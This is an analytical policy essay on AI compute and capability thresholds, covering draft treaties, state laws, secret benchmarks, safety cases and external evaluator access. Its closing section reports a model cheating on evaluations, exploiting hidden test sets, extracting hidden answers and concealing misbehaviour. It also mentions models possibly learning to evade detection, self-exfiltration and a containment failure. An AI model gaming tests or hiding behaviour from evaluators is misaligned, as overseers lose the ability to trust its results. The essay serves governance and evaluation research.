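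- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must submit its code, its data and an estimate of the computation before it starts. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is banned.
- For models that already existed when the treaty took effect, any further training above 10^23 FLOP is banned.
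- Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s must be in a declared facility that inspectors can monitor.

The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving vehicles. Under the draft, any other development that breaks the training limits without the body's authorisation counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. This presumption serves the same purpose as a capability test in a company's policy, but inspectors do not have to prove what a hidden model could do.

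The drafters set the ban slightly below the computation used for models near the frontier in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, partly to leave room for better algorithms. The monitoring limit is high enough that hobbyists will not cross it by accident, and models of that size had so far seemed harmless. The drafters added a separate limit on further training because between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had released the weights of many of these models, so a treaty could no longer prevent people from using them, but it might prevent large modifications.

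The 16-chip threshold is a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, which few individuals would spend, and they would take years to reach the amount of training compute that is banned. A lower threshold would give more protection, but smaller clusters are harder to find, and the drafters already expect the 16-chip threshold to be difficult to enforce.

Other proposals set much higher limits. The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, which also covers Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) and *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues. It converts computing speeds into equivalent numbers of H100 chips, assuming 10^15 FLOP per second per chip.

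| Proposal | Oversight starts | Ban starts | Limits on hardware or speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring) | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of older models | Registration above 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None given | 10^25 FLOP | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | 10^27 FLOP | Licence from 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s), ban from 10^19 (10,000 H100s) |
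| Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | 10^27 FLOP | Licence from 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s), ban from 10^20 (100,000 H100s) |

The entry for Al Ramiah and colleagues is firmer than their wording. They mention 10^25 FLOP as an example of an "initial ceiling" from regulatory proposals, above which scrutiny would increase. The proposals also differ in what they count. In *Keep the Future Human*, the total for a model's output includes the computation used to run the model as well as to train it.

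### Why the numbers differ a thousandfold

The bans in the table start at thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and the thresholds for oversight vary just as widely. MIRI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model of early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Training it from scratch would break the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but would fall below the licensing level for training in the proposals by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues.

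The gap comes partly from what each proposal is meant to prevent. Aguirre wants to prohibit superintelligence and full artificial general intelligence (AGI) while allowing supervised systems that compete with human experts, which requires a limit above today's models. MIRI also says its main aim is to prevent superintelligence, but it recommends keeping new models below the existing frontier because nobody knows how far beyond it the danger begins.

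Nobody has shown how much computation it would take to create a superintelligence or an automated AI researcher. This uncertainty probably accounts for more of the gap than any disagreement about evidence. MIRI compares it to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, when the sensible thing is to brake. It admits that its own limit is a gamble that 10^24 FLOP would not be enough to build superintelligence with the algorithms and data available before the treaty. One reader who replied to MIRI's explanation thought that 10^20 FLOP might be enough. A single H100 chip could perform that much computation in little more than a day, and no inspectorate could prevent it.

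MIRI expected its treaty to take effect one or two years after it was proposed, by which time a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a better model, so it chose a lower limit. A higher limit is easier to monitor because the runs that exceed it need more chips, but MIRI gave this little weight. It accepted that its limit was far below those in existing European and Californian rules.

The history of these proposals also suggests that the limits are judgements about acceptable risk. Scholefield and colleagues found thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP in earlier treaty proposals. Miotti co-wrote the proposal with the lowest threshold in 2023, then later proposed licensing from 10^25 FLOP with other colleagues. A ban at 10^27 FLOP can be reasonable if the licensing authority below it is competent and developers apply for licences. A covert developer will not apply, so the ban may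 be the first rule that obliges anyone to stop its training run. By then, the developer could have done a thousand times as much training as MIRI would allow.

### How better algorithms wear the limit down

A fixed limit on computation becomes weaker as researchers learn to reach the same level of ability with less computation. If the computation needed for a given level falls by a factor of *g* each year, a model that needs *C*₀ today will need *C*₀ / *g*^*t* after *t* years. With *g* = 3, a model that needed 10^25 FLOP would need about 1.1 × 10^24 two years later. That would be just above the level banned in the MIRI draft and far below the level at which Aguirre's licensing begins.

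MIRI's team used the threefold figure in 2025, citing research published the year before, but noted that newer data seemed to show a much faster trend. Barnett gives the range of estimates as 3 to 60 times a year. It makes an enormous difference which of them is right:

| Yearly improvement | Computation needed after two years | Time to fall from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP | Time to fall from 10^25 to 10^22 FLOP |
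|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 times | 10^23 FLOP | 1 year | 3 years |
| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP | 7 months | 20 months |

At the fastest rate, within two years MIRI's draft would require no permission to train a model that only a large company could train today. A person with 16 chips could then train it in less than a week.

One way to estimate how quickly the computation needed for a given ability falls is to look for models that match an earlier level of ability with less computation than any model before them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this method to check its results. The method can overstate progress, because a small new model may equal an older one on the tests that researchers use and still be worse at other tasks. The relevant rate for a treaty is the one for the dangerous ability itself, which nobody has measured.

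Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They worry more about sudden improvements than steady ones, because an authority can anticipate steady progress and lower its limits in time.

A covert programme makes this worse because it can use every improvement that other researchers publish while keeping its own secret. The authority would base its limits on the algorithms it knew about. If the programme secretly made its algorithms ten times more efficient, it could do with 10^23 FLOP what everyone else believed took 10^24.

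### Three ways round a training limit

A developer can improve a finished model instead of training a new one. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in the original training. For DeepSeek-R1, 1% would be about 4 × 10^22 FLOP. MIRI's draft would require monitoring of a run that size but would not automatically ban it, since the ban on further training starts at 10^23 FLOP.

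That ban also fits poorly with the 16-chip line. On the drafters' own assumptions, 16 chips could carry out 10^23 FLOP of further training in about 73 days, or in six months on the slower assumptions used earlier. The treaty forbids this training but does not require anyone to monitor a cluster that small. A small group that wanted to remove an old model's refusals, or make it better at a dangerous task, would have a realistic chance of finishing.

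Developers can also get around a threshold on training computation by using more computation at run time. Letting a model reason for longer, or having it produce many answers and choosing the best, improves results without more training. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that none of the existing threshold regimes it surveyed places any duty on developers because of run-time computation. Barnett replies that if a model needs a lot of run-time computation to be dangerous, the work may be feasible only on large clusters, which a treaty would already be monitoring. This is a fair answer if a state or company would need thousands of chips, but it doesn't cover cases where a modest amount of run-time computation is enough.

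Aguirre deals with run-time computation more directly, by counting it. *Keep the Future Human* proposes accounting rules under which the total for an output includes the computation behind the model's training, its data and its input. If another AI produced part of the input, that AI's computation counts too, and so on back to the point where a person made a significant change. These rules would close the loophole in principle, but an inspector would need the developer's full records to apply them. Counting chips would not be enough, so the measure would lose much of the simplicity that made computation attractive.

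The most serious objection is that people can obtain a powerful model without training one, by stealing its weights or downloading weights that its developer has released. Either takes almost no computation. Barnett thinks a dangerous model could very probably run on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor, and that it might then be effectively impossible to stop people from using it. The only good remedy he offers is to prevent anyone from training such a model.

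MIRI's plan therefore depends on a treaty being in place before the first dangerous model exists. Scher and colleagues allow people to keep using existing models because, in August 2025, those models did not clearly seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. A year later, Barnett still treated existing models as safe enough to run. That is harder to accept now that OpenAI has rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity. Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes any that can directly cause catastrophic harm or substantially help to build a more dangerous model. The rating does not prove that Astra meets either condition, but it is reason enough to check that existing models are safe enough to run before basing a treaty on that assumption.

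### Low limits, research bans and revision

The drafters' first defence against these problems is to set the limit low. If a dangerous model needs 10^26 FLOP today, a ban at 10^24 leaves a hundredfold margin, and the ban would fail only after improvements in efficiency or run-time methods had used up that margin. This would take about four years if the improvement were threefold each year, but just over one year if it were sixtyfold.

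Scher and colleagues therefore combine the limits with restrictions on research. Their draft restricts work that would greatly improve general-purpose AI or cut the computation it needs, as well as work on better AI chips and ways to manufacture them. It also restricts research on distributed training, in which separate clusters work on one model. On the assumptions used earlier, a hundred clusters of 16 chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in 18 days if communication between them didn't slow them down. This would be illegal because the draft treats clusters that work together as a single cluster, but better methods of distributed training would make it easier to hide.

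The drafters acknowledge that research bans are normally a bad idea. They argue that without one, the limit would have to keep falling until it applied to ordinary home computers, and they consider such a limit intrusive and hard to monitor. In their view, a treaty can restrict a few thousand researchers now or a very large number of computer owners later. The argument is persuasive if governments want the limit to last for decades, as MIRI does. A government that only wanted to delay the largest training runs for a year would probably not need a research ban.

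Almost every proposal also provides for revision. Miotti and a co-author suggested in 2023 that the treaty's members meet at least once a year, while other researchers want a review every couple of months. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

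However, the authority cannot keep lowering its limit indefinitely. To keep pace with a threefold yearly improvement, it would have to divide the limit by three every year, and a ban that began at 10^24 FLOP would reach 10^22 FLOP after about four years. The ban would then prohibit runs that 16 unregistered chips could finish in one to three weeks, so the authority would have to register smaller clusters as well.

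The authority also needs a way to choose the new limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest giving models a broad set of capability tests and lowering the limit when one of them reaches a given level with less computation than before. Scher and colleagues would evaluate models from the monitored band between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, partly to find out whether algorithms were improving despite the ban. In both cases, the limit on computation relies on the capability tests it was supposed to replace. These tests are easier to arrange than tests of a hidden model, because the authority can use models whose developers cooperate. But testing those models reveals only the improvements that their own developers have made or learned about. If a covert programme has found a better algorithm, the authority will keep using a limit that is too high until the algorithm becomes known.

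## The case against relying on capability or compute lines

Critics of capability and compute thresholds object that neither measures harm. Some would estimate the risk of harm directly, and others would regulate the developer regardless of what its latest model can do. Critics also argue that, in practice, a developer who knows where a threshold lies can plan around it, and that an authority that waits for a developer to cross it may act too late.

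### Measuring the risk itself

A risk threshold states how likely a harm of a given severity may become before the developer has to act. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because harm depends on more than a model's ability. It also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how competent they are, whether they can access it and how well society has prepared.

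The calculation multiplies likelihood by severity. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one group a decade makes a serious attempt at a biological attack, or 0.1 attempts a year. A new model raises the chance that an attempt succeeds by 3 percentage points, and a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. The expected number of extra deaths is:

0.1 × 0.03 × 10,000 = 30 a year

If the regulator's limit were one expected death a year, the developer could not release the model as it stood. Safeguards that stopped 99% of attempted misuse would lower the estimate to 0.3, and the developer could then release the model even though its capabilities had not changed. A capability threshold can also call for safeguards, but it gives no figure for how effective they have to be.

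Other dangerous industries already set limits on risk itself. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler and colleagues point out that measuring AI risk in a common unit, such as deaths or dollars, lets a regulator hold cyber attacks and biological weapons to the same standard, whereas separate capability thresholds might allow far more risk in one domain than in the other.

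Outcome-based thresholds are a similar approach. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* describes a process in which the developer lists outcomes it considers intolerable, writes scenarios in which someone uses a model to cause them, and tests whether its model could "uniquely enable" one of them. Meta published a policy of this type in February 2025. The scenarios should stay useful longer than any particular test, and the developer does not need to estimate the probability of every possible misuse. But the word "uniquely" could create a loophole. If two companies had models that could each help with the same attack, then, taken literally, neither model would uniquely enable it, and both might pass.

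The probabilities are the weak point of a risk threshold. All three inputs in the example above are guesses, since there is little data from past incidents and assessors must rely mostly on models and expert judgement. If each input could be ten times too high or too low, the true figure could be anywhere between 0.03 and 30,000 deaths a year. A limit of one death falls inside that range, so two honest assessors could reach opposite decisions, and a dishonest one could easily produce the answer the company wanted. Koessler and colleagues suggest splitting the estimate into stages, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, and giving each stage to a different assessor. This would make the result harder to rig, but the assessors would still lack data.

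Choosing the risk limit is also hard, even for industries with long records. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, one British standard for transporting dangerous substances allows a likelihood of one in a million a year, while a Swiss standard for fixed installations and tunnels allows one in 100 billion. An AI regulator would also have to choose the baseline for measuring how much risk a model adds. If a company may include its competitors' future models in that baseline, its own model adds less risk, and every company can excuse its own recklessness by saying it expects the others to be reckless.

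Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum takes a similar view, calling capability thresholds "an effective compromise" until risk estimates improve. This conclusion is convenient for the companies behind the Forum, but it is hard to fault while risk estimates can be wrong by a factor of a thousand in either direction.

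Secrecy makes the estimates worse. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence about attackers and weak points in society. An authority facing a covert programme has, at best, only that intelligence. It also cannot see the developer's safeguards, and safeguards accounted for the difference between 30 expected deaths and 0.3. A risk estimate might help the authority decide how much effort to put into the search, but as a trigger for a response it would be little more than a suspicion expressed as a number.

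### Regulating the developer

Other critics would apply the rules to companies rather than to individual models. Much of what makes frontier AI safe or dangerous depends on how the company behaves, including how well it guards its weights, whether it reports its test results truthfully, and how it treats employees who object. Duties on a company can cover models it never releases. Better algorithms make a compute threshold less effective, but they do not weaken one based on revenue. If hiding a test result is itself an offence, a prosecutor can act without proving what the hidden model could do.

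Three American states have moved in this direction. California was first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in 2025. New York's *S. 8828* then replaced the original text of the state's RAISE Act with one much closer to California's. Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois details below come from the engrossed bill, a version from before final passage.

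The state laws still use compute thresholds. Each covers a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. The heavier duties fall on a "large" frontier developer, which together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York originally defined "large" by computation as well, but switched to revenue when it amended the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The EU AI Act has a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", and puts extra duties on its provider.

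| Law | Who has the main duties | Internal use | Deadline for reporting an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Summary of risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | 15 days after discovery |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same | Every three months, or on another schedule that the state accepts | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
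| Illinois, SB 315 (engrossed bill) | Same | Every three months, or on another schedule that the state accepts | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that an incident occurred |
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Generally no duties for a model used only in internal processes | "Without undue delay" |

In the three states, even smaller frontier developers must report incidents, and all frontier developers must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

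These deadlines are less useful against a hidden capability than they look, because the states define an incident narrowly. They list four kinds: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. "Catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model passing a company's highest threshold in a test without hurting anyone would not count. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 might not have counted either. Nobody died, so that would probably depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and how much that had raised the risk of catastrophe.

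The three-monthly summaries are more useful for overseeing internal models. They cover any assessment of catastrophic risk from a company's internal use of its models, so they could reveal a dangerous ability before release. But a company that assessed this risk just after sending one summary could wait almost three months to report the result. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) points out that SB 53 doesn't define "internal use", so a company might argue that testing a model, or using it to help train the next one, does not count.

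The laws do not set a capability threshold either. A large developer has to publish a framework that describes its own thresholds, and then comply with it. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote in its analysis of SB 53 that the bill prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures. A developer could therefore set lax thresholds and obey the law by keeping to them.

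Illinois goes furthest in checking whether companies comply. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the only one of the three states to require an independent audit every year, starting in 2028. The engrossed bill gives auditors access to everything they reasonably need, although the company may make them read documents on its premises and restrict their notes. The auditor reports on whether the company has followed the rules, including its own framework, but does not have to decide whether the framework is good enough. Under a draft federal bill from June 2026, auditors would also have judged whether the company's measures were adequate for catastrophic risk and, if not, recommended others, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. In return, the bill would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years.

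How much these laws achieve will depend on choices that California has yet to make. *Trust but Verify*, which Ziosi (2026) wrote with Scott Singer and others for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes SB 53 as a system in which companies design their own safety practices and publish the evidence, and the government checks their claims. The law's immediate product is information, which should help legislators write better rules later. Yet the paper, written a year after the law passed, still lists open questions, including which companies such policies should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also recommends that California build up its capacity for evaluation, ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

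All of this assumes that the developer takes part. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three state laws a de facto national standard, because frontier developers will operate in those states as well as elsewhere in the country. That is true of companies with customers, but a laboratory that sold nothing and stayed out of New York would fall outside the RAISE Act, which covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

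If an undeclared developer did fall within one of these laws, the authorities would have different tools:

- California has no register of developers. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish its framework or report an incident, but first has to learn that it exists. A tip from the public or an employee is the likeliest way.
- New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to develop a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, and they publish a list of those that have filed. A missing name could draw attention. The daily penalty for not filing is $1,000, while a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in about $1.4 million a day. Other violations can cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.
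- Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if the provider never notified it. It still has to find out about the model.

The definitions also leave gaps where covert programmes are most likely. The New York law and the Illinois bill define a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental body, so neither covers a state project. California's SB 53 excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. The duty to report on internal use would not cover a well-funded start-up with no sales and no rich affiliate, however large its training run. Nor would it cover a small group that uses fewer than 10^26 operations for training, or the developer of a model like DeepSeek-V3.

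The critics do have a good case when a known company conceals a test result. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. It also protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. A capability threshold alone would give these employees no reason to feel safe speaking up, and they may be the only people who know what the test found.

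### Keeping the threshold secret

Once a threshold is published, developers know exactly what to avoid. A company could avoid the three state laws by stopping training just short of 10^26 operations. If it knew the questions in a capability test, it could train its model to fail them or withhold tools that would help the model pass. If a treaty's inspectors were known to ignore clusters of up to 16 H100s, a covert programme could keep each of its clusters within that limit. On this view, an authority should keep at least part of its threshold secret.

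The main example is the American Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026. Anthropic had recently given a restricted group of organisations access to Claude Mythos, a model that finds and exploits software flaws. R&D World (2026) reports that it flagged more than 10,000 serious, previously unknown flaws across roughly 50 partners. The order uses cyber ability as its trigger, measures it with a classified benchmark, and leaves the administration to define a "covered frontier model". Developers of such models may give the government access for up to 30 days before their planned release to other trusted partners, an arrangement the order describes as voluntary.

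Classifying the benchmark has advantages. Developers cannot train a model to score higher or lower on questions they have never seen, so officials would not have the doubts that OpenAI had about GPT-6 Astra's first cyber score. A classified test can also draw on intelligence about attackers' methods, and it may include flaws in important software that would be dangerous to publish before they are fixed.

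A secret threshold makes the people in charge less accountable, because outsiders cannot check whether they kept to it. An administration could move the line to spare a favoured company or trouble another, and nobody outside would know. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, called the classification of the scheme's details "egregious" in comments that Transformer collected. He also thought the order was laying the groundwork for a licensing system. If he is right, the secrecy becomes harder to defend, because a company would need permission to release a model under criteria it could not read. By contrast, when California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions in SB 53, it has to favour ones that outsiders can verify and that let a developer know before training whether they apply.

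A secret benchmark in a voluntary scheme also gives little protection against a developer who would game it, because that developer can decline to take part. Dave Kasten, quoted in the same collection, considered the 30-day review a reasonable compromise but thought the bigger question was how much the government learns about models in internal use. He noted that Anthropic had used Mythos internally for about a month before the government knew of it. The pace of releases may also put pressure on the review. R&D World cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading laboratory's frontier models at 49 days in 2026, down from about 170 in 2023, and a full 30-day review would take up most of those 49 days.

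An authority could perhaps keep the useful part of the secrecy by classifying only the test questions and changing them often, while publishing the ability it is worried about, the score that counts as a crossing and the response that follows. A court or an independent inspector with a security clearance could check that officials had applied the same standard to everyone. This would not work for a compute threshold, because the number is itself the rule and developers cannot obey it without knowing it. To deal with developers who stop just short of 10^26, the authority can set the limit with a margin and examine some of the runs below it.

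### Proving safety before training

The last criticism is that an authority responds only after a threshold is crossed, which in some cases may be too late however good the monitoring is. This applies to every threshold, public or secret. Even with no detection lag (*L* = 0), the time to decide and act, *D* + *R*, has to fit within *H*, the time from the crossing until harm can no longer be prevented. If a model could copy itself out of a laboratory within days, or speed up the development of its successors within weeks, *H* might be shorter than any government's *D* + *R*.

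The usual reply is to set the threshold lower. If a model crosses the lower level *M* days before it reaches the dangerous one, the authority gains those days, and the condition becomes *D* + *R* ≤ *M* + *H* − *L*. This safety margin works as long as *M* is large and reasonably predictable. When ability comes in jumps, a model may pass both levels in the same training run, which makes *M* almost zero.

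Critics who doubt that anyone can predict *M* want to reverse the burden of proof, so that a developer would have to show that a training run is acceptably safe before starting it. Developers would usually do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose in a stated setting. Koessler and colleagues mention safety cases as an established way for a regulator to examine the reasoning behind a company's risk estimates. They also say that a risk threshold could govern the decision to start a large training run.

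A safety case for a training run would probably take one of two forms. The developer might use results from smaller models to predict that the larger one will not learn to do anything catastrophic. Or it might accept that the model could become dangerous but argue that no harm would result, because the weights are secure, monitors watch the model throughout, regular tests would detect a dangerous ability, and staff can stop the run in time. A reviewer would look for the weakest of these claims and ask what would happen if it were false.

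Both arguments are difficult to make today. The first needs a forecast of particular abilities, which MIRI thinks nobody can provide. The second relies on containment, which failed at OpenAI in July 2026. A regulator who insisted on strong evidence might have to refuse every large run, which would make the safety case requirement a ban in effect. If the regulator accepted weak evidence instead, it would get a long document from the developer, who has the most to gain, and would struggle to find reviewers who knew enough to challenge it and did not work for a developer.

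Supporters can reply that a refusal would be the right result. If a company cannot explain why a run is safe, the people who would bear the risk have a reason to ask it to wait. This argument is most persuasive for AI that improves itself, where a mistake would be hardest to reverse. Simon Mattias Koser, a founder of the AI start-up Tzafon, generally doubts that a pause is feasible, but told R&D World that recursive self-improvement may need a different approach: "let's not build it until we know it's safe". The same demand would be a considerable burden and probably prevent very little harm if a run only repeated an earlier one with slightly more data.

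No law yet requires this much. New York and Illinois require large developers to submit a filing before training a frontier model, but it contains names, addresses, owners and contact details, and nothing about safety. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they review risks when they decide to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, but by then the model already exists. OpenAI's policy blueprint of June 2026 called for a mandatory government evaluation of the most capable models, though Transformer reports that it would not let the evaluators approve or block a release. The November proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, for agreed monitoring improvements before each new threshold, resembles a safety case because the developer has to meet a condition before proceeding, but it would be an agreement among the companies themselves.

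A covert developer would not submit a safety case. But if every large training run needed approval, an authority would only have to show that a run had taken place without approval, much as under MIRI's draft treaty. The rule would have to define "large", though, and the obvious measure is FLOP, so a rule meant to replace the compute threshold would still need one to identify the runs it covers.

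## Whether a crossing can be measured from outside

A rule about what a model can do works only if someone can test the model, and what testers learn depends on how much access the developer gives them. At one extreme, outside evaluators work in the developer's offices and watch a model during training. At the other, they have no access and must infer the model's abilities from its effects, which is the position a covert developer wants every outsider to be in.

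### Levels of access

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to bringing in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they can observe models during training, follow decisions about building and deploying them, and speak directly to staff. Such a team could learn of a test result at about the same time as the developer, which is the shortest detection lag possible for an outsider. Anthropic concedes that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it.

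In October Anthropic began giving this access to METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risk, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing what was removed. By contrast, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs approval to publish.

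In an earlier project at Anthropic, METR used deep access to reach findings that no outsider could have worked out from the company's public products. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the change to help from AI.

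However, readers cannot check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. This concern is reasonable, but the redactions mean that the public has to trust METR's judgement.

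In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considered it "plausible" that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR published the review 113 days after that date. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, making the stronger claim that Anthropic seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Whether the threshold had been crossed was still a matter of interpretation, even though Anthropic was cooperating and METR had the data. An inspector dealing with an uncooperative developer should expect at least as much doubt.

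Embedded evaluation also depends on the company's goodwill. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the companies still have considerable control over what evaluators investigate and publish. It also cites an open letter from evaluators arguing that embedded assessors should have no other significant business with the laboratory. Accenture, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with the company.

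Testing shortly before release is an older and more limited arrangement. The evaluator usually receives the version of the model that the company plans to release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The company may also have used the model internally for a long time before the test. Pre-release testing can establish that a particular version has an ability, but not when the developer first had a model with that ability.

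Outsiders who can use only the public product can test it for as long as they like, and thousands of them may try. But the developer's safeguards may block the dangerous tasks, and its best model may be unreleased. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace of progress had not changed, apart from a jump at Claude Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. An outsider relying on public products would therefore have noticed it late, even though Anthropic was not running a covert programme.

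### Why a good test gives only a lower bound

If a model completes a dangerous task in a fair test, the tester knows it can do the task. A failure is much less informative, because weak elicitation might have caused it. Scher notes that putting an upper bound on an AI's capabilities is not currently feasible.

A test result can go out of date quickly. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. The earlier one completed 3 of 10 runs and the later one 6 of 10, so the first result was not the model's limit. However, ten runs per checkpoint are too few to show how much the model improved. If both checkpoints really succeeded 45% of the time, the later one would still complete at least three more runs than the earlier one about one time in eight, by chance alone.

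A model that recognises a test may also deliberately fail it or hide behaviour that would worry the testers. METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol focused on ability, but METR's own observations and incidents that OpenAI shared also showed the model cheating and concealing misbehaviour. METR (2026) found it partly reassuring that the misbehaviour was so visible, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR might be more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because those models could have learned to evade detection. An evaluator who sees only the final version of a model may therefore be unable to tell whether a clean result means that the model is safe or that it is good at passing tests.

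Another limit is the difficulty of the tasks. When a model can do nearly everything in a test, its score stops rising even if its ability keeps improving. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. Evaluators can write longer and harder tasks, but this takes time, and they have to finish before the next model can do nearly all the old ones.

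METR's attempt to measure Sol ran into several of these problems at once. Its main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length means how long the task would take a skilled person. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software. In some intermediate submissions it included exploits that revealed information about a hidden set of tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored such attempts:

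| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do, although a cyber evaluator would want to know that it can break into the test software. Discarding the attempts left METR without data on several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

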